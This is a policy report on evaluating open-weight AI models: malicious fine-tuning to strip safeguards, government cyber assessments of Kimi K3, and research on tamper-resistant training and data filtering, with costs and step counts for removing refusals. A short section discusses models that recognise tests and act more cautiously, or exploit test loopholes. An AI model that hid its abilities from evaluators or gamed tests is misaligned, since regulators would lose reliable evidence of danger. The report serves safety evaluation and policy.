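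The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, sorts attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users, in the lowest tier, rely on ready-made tools to get round refusals, while attackers in the top tier have money and expertise comparable to the developer's. When weights are open, a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for ordinary users to download. Testers of an open model therefore have to plan for the strongest attacker who might share a modified version.

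The testers then need tasks that stand in for the harm. In biology, most of these are harmless proxies, such as finding a mistake in a laboratory protocol, because nobody can safely test the harmful task itself. Cyber tests can be more realistic, especially in simulated networks such as "The Last Ones", which UK AISI built because short tasks only test each skill in isolation. Testers can also ask experts to probe the model by hand, or run an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, but it is slow and needs many people.

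The next job is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Testers give the model tools, time and repeated attempts. They also have to get past its refusals, because a refused question scores zero even if the model could have answered it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks.

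A raw score means little without a comparison. Comparing it with human experts' scores shows whether the model has reached a skilled person's level, and comparing it with existing models' scores gives an idea of the marginal risk. Someone then has to decide whether the results cross a threshold. OpenAI's internal rules, for example, class a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A government would have to choose its own threshold for blocking a release.

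### Why testing the shipped model isn't enough

An attacker can get an open model to do whatever testers got it to do, and can then train it further. Tests of the released version therefore give a lower bound on the danger.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by the research group FAR.AI, compares Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap in dangerous capability between the two versions grew with model size. These models are now old, but the trend is a reason to be wary of reassuring results from a small model when its developer is about to publish a much larger one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly treats malicious fine-tuning as a required part of any worst-case assessment of open weights.

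When Moonshot introduced its latest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether it succeeded depends partly on how capable the model becomes if someone trains it on the kind of data Moonshot left out, which testing only the released version can't show.

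Z.ai and Concordia AI write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from the weights. That holds only if the testers are at least as capable as every later attacker. Otherwise, they have only raised the lower bound, which is still useful but much less reassuring.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The fullest published example comes from OpenAI, which tried to make its own open model dangerous before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) worked with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model of this quality but couldn't build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's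 best internal methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

Another round of training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact.

For biology, they rewarded the model for solving specialist problems and trained it to browse the web while solving them. Early experiments showed that it was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so they added exercises in that skill. They then ran four tests, comparing the retrained model with human experts and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse.

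| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Spotting errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
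| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. The released version scored zero on the written answers because it declined to give any, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline. The retrained model remained below the experts on debugging protocols despite the extra exercises. The team also ran four tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

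The cyber training achieved much less. It used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give plausible reasons. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or dropped a promising approach too early. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source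 code for flaws, but they would likely be noticed on someone else's network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and it published the weights.

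That conclusion relies heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High. A model that did no better than o3 was presumably below High as well, but if the company had misjudged o3, it would probably have misjudged gpt-oss too. In biology there was also little room for error, because OpenAI had started treating its ChatGPT Agent as High only a few weeks before.

The researchers acknowledge what they might have missed. Their training data were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, although other studies had got better results with software that helps a model keep track of its work and delegate parts of it. They also didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some evidence that restoring them would not bring quick gains, since gpt-oss did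 about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained on about twice as much biology-related data.

The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because it compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen that an attacker could have improved. The team lacked the capacity to retrain these rival open models.

The method has remained more useful than the scores. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and said developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

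### Few developers have done the same

OpenAI hoped the study would guide other developers. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (March 2026), in their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from pre-release adversarial fine-tuning. The review's 22 authors include researchers from AISI and Hugging Face, so they were well placed to hear of one.

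Later developers have taken some useful steps in this direction. According to Z.ai and Concordia AI, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before Z.ai published the weights. Moonshot has described its data removal. Neither precaution is a published attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible.

The lack of a standard procedure is part of the problem. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. Z.ai, one of China's leading open developers, has endorsed, at least on paper, a framework that calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. That makes it harder to dismiss the requirement as an American attempt to hold back Chinese models.

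### The government assessment of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the weights were public. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and said the weights would follow by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI posted their results on the 23rd. According to Forkast, Moonshot published the weights on the 27th.

The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They used one public benchmark, the 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the simulated corporate network. On the benchmark, which also gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack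 on the network without help in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

This is solid evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. However, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for a criminal the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the alternatives was probably smaller than the gap in scores. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability also has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark.

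The assessment also had no biology tests, and the testers do not report any fine-tuning, so the results are a lower bound on what people could do with the weights a week later. Both gaps matter a great deal for an open release. AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once it could download the model. Those would give a better comparison with other open models, but they would come too late to affect the release.

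The assessment wasn't a condition of release either. Moonshot had announced the release date before the results appeared, and neither institute had the power to stop a company in Beijing. The Chinese government could have stopped the release, and Webster infers from its inaction that officials did not consider the open distribution of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Two institutes produced a useful preliminary result within a week of the launch, which is encouraging for a government worried about delay. A proper fine-tuning test would take longer.

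### How much testing is proportionate

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, that developers are using the wrong tests for open models. They say existing practice was developed around closed models and neglects the additional risks of publishing the weights. They proposed evaluation approaches meant to be proportional to those risks and checked them against 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

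Proportional evaluation would mean considerably more testing for the most capable models than developers do now, but would spare many other models that extra testing. Under Z.ai and Concordia AI's version, a model that went beyond the closed frontier would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one at the frontier would go through standard tests. Developers of models well below the frontier would do a simplified evaluation and otherwise rely on industry self-governance.

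Distance from the frontier is a poor measure of danger, though, when the frontier keeps moving. A model can be well behind the best closed systems of December 2026 and still be better at hacking than anything that existed in 2025. A sensible rule would therefore also require the full test for any model that reached a fixed level of skill, however far ahead its competitors were.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that if two evaluations are equally effective, the regulator should require the less burdensome one. That is hard to do at present, so the paper calls on researchers to document how burdensome and how informative their tests are.

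The costs known so far vary widely. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run, ten attempts by GLM-5.2 at the simulated corporate network would cost about $460 in computing. Simple fine-tuning attacks can also be cheap, since even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI's imagined attacker, by contrast, has a budget in the millions. No one could afford to try every plausible attack, because small changes in the data or settings can alter the outcome, and researchers don't yet know which variations they can safely skip.

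Good biology tests also take a lot of experts' time. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. It kept 52 of more than 100 submissions and had 12 other experts take the test. A small developer could hardly do this for each release, but a government institute could pay to develop a test once and use the same questions for every model.

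A government could reasonably start with cheap tests, including a basic fine-tuning attack, for any model that might be near a dangerous level. It could then reserve the million-dollar version for models that score well on the cheap ones.

### Models that recognise tests, and results that expire

Z.ai and Concordia AI warn that frontier models exploit loopholes in tests as well as recognising them. These behaviours distort results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test may act more cautiously than usual and so look safer than it is, while one that finds the answers online looks more skilled than it is. To prevent the second problem, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their puzzles, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

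Malicious fine-tuning offers some protection against a model that holds back in tests, because the training rewards the model for succeeding. A model might still hold back during the training. But a tester assessing misuse risk mainly needs to find the abilities an attacker could find. If a well-equipped team can't bring out an ability by training the model to use it, most criminals will have trouble doing so too.

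An evaluation result that was accurate before release can also be out of date a year later. UK AISI found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before. AISI's researchers concluded that large jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. With open weights, outsiders can make such improvements too, by training the model further or building better tools around it.

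The framework calls for repeating the relevant tests whenever a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. That works well for a developer preparing a new version. Once weights are public, a new test can warn defenders but cannot undo the release. A government should therefore ask for some margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, because nobody has good data on how much typical models improve once outsiders work on them.

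### When the tester belongs to a rival state

Developers have an interest in passing their own tests, and rival governments have an interest in the results too. A reader in Beijing could take the Kimi K3 assessment as reassurance about safety or as an advertisement for American models. Independent groups such as SaferAI can help test a model's ordinary behaviour, but Z.ai and Concordia AI say that a proper audit of an open-weight model needs full access to its weights and internal workings.

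If each state tested only its own developers' models, Washington would have little reason to believe a reassuring report from a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing would have little reason to believe one from CAISI.

This is easier to deal with when weights are open, because after the release anyone can download the exact model the testers described and repeat their work. If a Chinese institute reported that fine-tuning barely improved a model's hacking, and British researchers then doubled its score on a modest budget, the discrepancy would be public within weeks. That would be too late to affect that model's release, but other countries would trust the institute's next report less. A state that wanted them to believe its results would therefore have a reason to test honestly.

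For this to work, the testers would have to publish enough for others to check their results. They could keep dangerous questions secret and still report the budget they assumed for the attacker, the number of attempts, the kinds of modification they tried, and the scores on a set of tasks that both countries hold.

### What would settle how far to trust the tests

In February 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian members of parliament that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. So for now, a government should treat a failed test as strong evidence of danger and a passed one as weaker evidence of safety. Several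 experiments could show how much weaker that evidence is.

The most direct approach would be for outside teams with different budgets to try to beat OpenAI's result, since anyone can download gpt-oss and try to push it past the scores that Wallace and colleagues reached. If well-funded teams using 2025 tools got little further, a developer's own worst-case test would look like a fair estimate of what attackers could have done at the time. Repeating the attempt with today's tools would show how quickly such an estimate goes out of date, which a government needs to know to set a margin.

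A second uncertainty is whether the proxies predict how much a model helps people in practice. Uplift trials on harmless laboratory work could show whether novices do better with a model that scores well on protocol questions. If the scores predict this poorly, governments might be blocking harmless models or approving dangerous ones.

A blind trial is needed to test how well evaluators find hidden abilities. One team would train a model to conceal a skill, and another, not told whether the model was hiding anything, would evaluate it as if for release. Chinese and American institutes could run the trial on small, harmless models without showing each other valuable unpublished weights. The share of hidden skills that the evaluators missed would give both governments a first estimate of how often a dangerous model might pass.

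## Whether safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning

In its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend and measured how dangerous the model became. In a test of tamper resistance, testers instead choose a level of danger, then measure how much an attacker has to spend to reach it.

Both tests measure the same curve, f(b), which is the highest harmful score that anyone can get out of a model with a budget of b. A worst-case evaluation measures f at a very large budget. If a model becomes dangerous at score s, its tamper resistance is the smallest budget that reaches s, or min{b : f(b) ≥ s}. A model whose curve never reaches s doesn't need safeguards. If the curve reaches s only at several million dollars, publishing the model might still be reasonable, because few criminals have that much money. That possibility makes tamper resistance attractive to a government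 that wants capable open models.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's fine-tuning budget in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads, or in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. Most safeguards that developers add after the main training have failed within a few hundred steps.

### Why refusal training comes off easily

Refusal training changes when a model answers but leaves what it knows largely in place, so an attacker only has to undo that training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

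*The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures a model's willingness and knowledge separately. Willingness is how often the model complies with dangerous requests, and knowledge is its score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of mostly harmless questions about related science. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this estimate changes when someone removes the safeguards.

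Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5 percent of requests about biological weapons. Versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95 percent, and 51 training examples were enough for one removal method. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on a knowledge test.

The gap grows with model size because larger models know more. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the one-billion-parameter model to about 85 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model. If both complied 95 percent of the time once their safeguards were removed, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the original models stayed below 0.05. The true difference in knowledge is probably larger than the difference between those products, since random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. The product is also a rough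 measure because it assumes that a model that does well on harmless questions would do equally well on dangerous ones. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models and attacks, running nine kinds of tampering against 21 open models, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful.

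The limit on how much ability a model can lose keeps the results realistic. Without this limit, one Qwen model scored high on harmfulness even though its score on the general test had fallen from 59 percent to 18 percent. A model in that state agrees to every request but is of little use to a criminal.

All 21 models had at most eight billion parameters, but a separate, shorter trial on two larger models gave no sign that size protects them. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, and the eight-billion version scored 0.83 under the same kind of attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

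### Training a model against its attackers

Tamper-resistant training adds simulated attacks to safety training. The best-known early method, TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), has two loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the model would have behaved better after that attack. After many rounds, malicious fine-tuning should remove the safeguards more slowly.

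Later tests contradicted the early claims of durability. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a rival method called RepNoise. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they found that small differences in an attacker's settings could be enough to remove the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR also damaged the model. Before any attack, a TAR version of Llama 3 scored about 18 percent on their general test, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. Its worst score for harmfulness was only 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's.

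Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defences, the best last several hundred steps. This gap can arise without bad faith, because outside teams try attacks that the developers didn't think of.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the WMDP biology questions. They attacked each defence at five learning rates, which set how far the weights move in each step. At the slowest rate, TAR resisted the attack for more than 500 steps. At the other four, it failed after roughly 66 to 126 steps, and most rival defences failed after 20 to 90. Since an attacker can choose the rate, TAR's result at the slowest one is only weak evidence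 of security.

They also offer a theory of why this is hard. Fine-tuning usually starts from weights already close to good ones for the new task, so the attacker doesn't have to change them much. A defender can still try to slow training by making the model's error bend more sharply as the weights change, so that large steps overshoot. For the fastest standard method in the simplest case, the number of steps grows with the square root of this curvature, so increasing it 100-fold would make an attack about ten times longer. Rosati and colleagues found a way to increase the curvature without changing the model's answers. But they also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can cancel it, with effort that rises only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own.

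A newer method, PATCHER, simulates much longer attacks during training and reuses each one for many rounds of defence to save computing time. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tests it mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After an attack of 2,000 steps with 200 harmful examples, the model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 16 to 71 percent of dangerous requests, depending on the attacker's data and the set of requests. With ordinary safety training, the range was 25 to 76 percent.

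PATCHER did best when the attacker's examples came from the same collection that its developers had used to simulate attacks. On one set of requests, it cut the share of harmful answers from 56 to 18 percent with examples from that collection, but only from 76 to 71 percent with examples from a less familiar one. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more data. If a government published its test data in advance, developers would probably produce models that resist fine-tuning on that data but on little other data.

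Defences of this kind may still protect against accidents. Hossain and colleagues tried a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Against this attack, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. The same safeguard could therefore reasonably pass a test of accidental harm by careless users but fail a test of deliberate attacks by criminals.

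### Leaving the material out

Malicious fine-tuning works quickly because it brings out knowledge the model already has. If the developer removes the relevant material from the data before training, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and more training steps.

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

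The filter had two stages. The first checked the training documents for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90 percent contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training.

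The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one, and they resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid those added safeguards. The researchers found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

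Ten thousand steps is a lot for this research but not for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

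In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how little medicine the model learned during training, and an attacker can make up the difference with far less computing power than repeating the training would take. Even so, undoing the word-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method that makes a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

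The newest result, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training text and, at regular intervals, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In a model with about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The model's general ability hardly suffered, though it also became somewhat worse at biology.

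These amounts of training are tiny, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens. The results need not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about biological threats. A model may learn a field's vocabulary and style well before its facts, which would explain at least part of the difference. The models also differed in size, subject and length of training. Any claim that a safeguard "survives 300 million tokens" should include what the attacker was trying to achieve.

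### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when shown the abstract that contained each answer. An attacker could therefore recover some of what the developer had removed by giving the model a search tool or a folder of papers.

Circuit breaking, a form of safety training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, was a partial remedy. Filtered models trained this way had difficulty using the abstracts, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

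This is less alarming if the attacker could have read the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a search tool can find the answer, a person can use the tool without the model. It is unclear how much a model adds by choosing the right papers, combining them and identifying what they leave out. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models with expertise in a field may have the same advantage. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

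Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text, as much of virology does. It does little to stop a model from being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests, because neither requires specialized knowledge. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need closely related skills. Moonshot's decision to remove cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore hard to judge from experiments on biology and medicine. The record is mixed even in biology, where Casper and colleagues interpret the gpt-oss study as a case in which one version of filtering did not work.

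### What a testable obligation would contain

A rule requiring robust safeguards would have to specify the attacker's budget, the modifications that testers try, the capability they measure, and the result that counts as a pass. Without these details, a developer could not comply with the rule, nor could a regulator check compliance.

The attacker's budget should be set in money and working time as well as training steps. An attacker can run 10,000 steps for the price of a hotel room but may need months to assemble the data. A budget in steps alone would therefore make filtering look weaker than it is if data are scarce, or stronger than it is if somebody has already put the data online. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who could train a comparable model themselves, and the rule should too, because no safeguard in the published weights would stop them.

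The assumed attack budget should not be based on what an ordinary criminal can afford, because a stronger team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone. If removing the safeguards costs the first attacker $100,000, later attackers may be able to use the reposted copy for free. Hosting sites could take down copies they recognise, which would help for a while.

Tests need to cover a range of modifications because safeguards that hold against one attack often fail against another. *TamperBench*, which uses nine attacks and searches over settings, is the best template available. It focuses on refusals, though, so a government would need to add tests for filtered models, including tests that give the model reference documents. Casper and colleagues list other changes that researchers have rarely tried against hardened models, such as merging two models or compressing one to run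 on cheaper hardware. Some of the attack data should stay secret, because PATCHER did much better against familiar examples.

Testers should measure whether the modified model gives correct and useful help, since willingness to answer proves little about capability. They also need to check that the questions require knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the WMDP biology test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Without this kind of check, a developer could fail the test because its model is good at guessing.

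The pass mark would then be the cost of the cheapest attack in the test that reached the dangerous score. Testers should ignore attacks that wreck the model, as Hossain and colleagues did with their 10 percent limit.

### An example with illustrative numbers

Suppose a developer wants to publish a large model that it has filtered to remove dangerous biology. Every number in this example is invented. The government considers a score of 50 on a secret set of laboratory questions dangerous, and a model passes if reaching 50 costs at least $100,000 in computing, data and staff time. The testers report the best score they got at each budget.

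| Attacker's budget | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning plus reference documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 22 |
| $1,000 | 24 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 33 | 53 |
| $100,000 | 46 | 61 |

The model passes when the attacker uses fine-tuning alone, because even $100,000 yields a score of only 46. Adding documents pushes the score past 50 for between $1,000 and $10,000, so the model fails at a tenth of that budget or less. A developer that tested only fine-tuning without documents could truthfully report that its safeguards withstood a $100,000 attack.

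The government would next want to know how much the model contributes to the scores in the second column. If novices with the same documents and last year's open model already score 51, the new model adds little at the $10,000 level and ten points at the $100,000 level. This comparison concerns marginal risk and belongs in the decision on release, but it shouldn't change the reported tamper resistance, which is still under $10,000.

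The testing would cost more than any single attack in the table. Nine kinds of attack with 40 settings each require 360 runs, which would cost $36,000 at $100 a run or $3.6 million at $10,000 a run. Testers could search widely with cheap runs and repeat only the most successful attacks on a larger budget. That would miss attacks that work only at a large scale, so testers should report how they divided the money.

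### A required pass or a published result

If governments required open models to pass a test of whether their safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning, almost every capable model would fail today. None of the 21 models in *TamperBench* kept refusing harmful requests after tampering. Models trained on filtered data did better in other tests, but they were small and still failed when attackers supplied the text that had been filtered out. For models with dangerous knowledge, requiring a pass would therefore work much like a full restriction, and a government that promotes open-weight releases would have good reason to refuse it.

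A developer can add refusal training in the last weeks before a release, but has to filter the training data before the main training begins. A company that failed the test might have to train the whole model again, so a rule announced this winter could fairly apply only to models that haven't started training.

A duty to publish the result is much easier to accept. It delays a release only by the length of the test, gives customers and other governments a figure to compare, and rewards developers that have done the expensive work. Developers could report the budget, the kinds of modification and the scores without explaining how the best attack worked. The drawback is that a company could publish a terrible result and still release the weights the next day.

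A government can close that gap without requiring every developer to pass a tamper-resistance test. It could judge each model as if it had no safeguards, and allow its release if it falls below the ceiling on dangerous capability. A developer whose model exceeded the ceiling could still publish it if its safeguards passed the test. Hardly any would pass for now, but the rule would give companies a reason to invest in filtering.

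Testing a model "as if its safeguards didn't exist" is harder when the safeguard is filtered training data, because filtering leaves nothing in the model to remove. The test would have to measure the model's score after a serious attempt to teach it what it lacks, with relevant documents available. A well-filtered model might stay under the ceiling on that test and need no special credit for filtering.

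### Evidence that would justify a pass mark

The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so outside teams could attack them with ten or a hundred times the original budget. If several teams tried different methods and none brought performance close to the unfiltered model's, a government could start to trust figures of this size. Experience with TAR is a reason to wait for those attempts before writing any number into a rule.

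Someone also has to repeat the work on a much larger model. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training. But Glarou and Jaggi found that the advantage of suppression over filtering grew from about 3 times to 20 times as their models went from 113 million to one billion parameters. Neither trend is much evidence about a model hundreds of times larger. The cheapest useful experiment might be for a developer already training a big model to train a moderate-sized filtered version too and give it to a government institute.

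It is also unclear how much the training data would cost. Researchers could give teams of biologists different budgets, ask each to assemble training material on a harmless subject that a model had never seen, and compare how much the model learned. If $5,000 of material did nearly as well as $200,000, data would not be much of an obstacle, and the case for a high pass mark based on filtering would fail. The same teams could test whether a filtered model with a search tool plans laboratory work as well as an unfiltered one.

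Finally, a government has to compare any pass mark with the attacker's other options. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already on Hugging Face, an attacker will remove that model's safeguards for a few dollars and ignore the one that costs $100,000 to break. Before setting a figure, a government would need the same test results for the best open models already available, including those from rival countries. It would also need reason to expect that the next ones will be filtered too.

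## Where to set a capability ceiling for open release

A government that wants a capability ceiling has to decide how capable an openly released model may be. So far, AI developers have set most capability thresholds themselves, in safety frameworks they publish voluntarily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks cover the same dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ in where they set their thresholds and in how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold.

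The lines mostly concern capability, although governments care about harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established risk management, which works from the likelihood and severity of a harm. Relying on capability is understandable, since nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack with an AI model's help. But each line then depends on unstated assumptions about attackers and defences, which may fail once anyone can download the model.

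### Meta's changing line

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) classified models by how much they could help cause particular catastrophes with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. A model was High risk if it gave an attacker "significant uplift", and Meta would not release it until mitigations had brought the risk down to Moderate. A model was Critical if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without it, and Meta would stop developing such a model if the risk could not be reduced. Meta gave no test scores for these levels because it thought the science of evaluation was too weak to support them, and senior leaders would decide case by case.

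Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This doesn't necessarily end the ceiling, because the old version also let Meta release a model after reducing its risk. For open weights, the effect depends on how strictly Meta applies its own description of the attacker. Meta promises to consider people who can continue training the model, and to train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. No model in *TamperBench* kept its safeguards against attackers like that, so a strict reading would still keep a High model's weights private.

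A looser reading is also possible. Meta's suggested example of acceptable risk in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical adversarial attacks. Those figures could be meaningful for a closed model, but they mean very little for an open one, since a few dozen training examples can remove the refusals.

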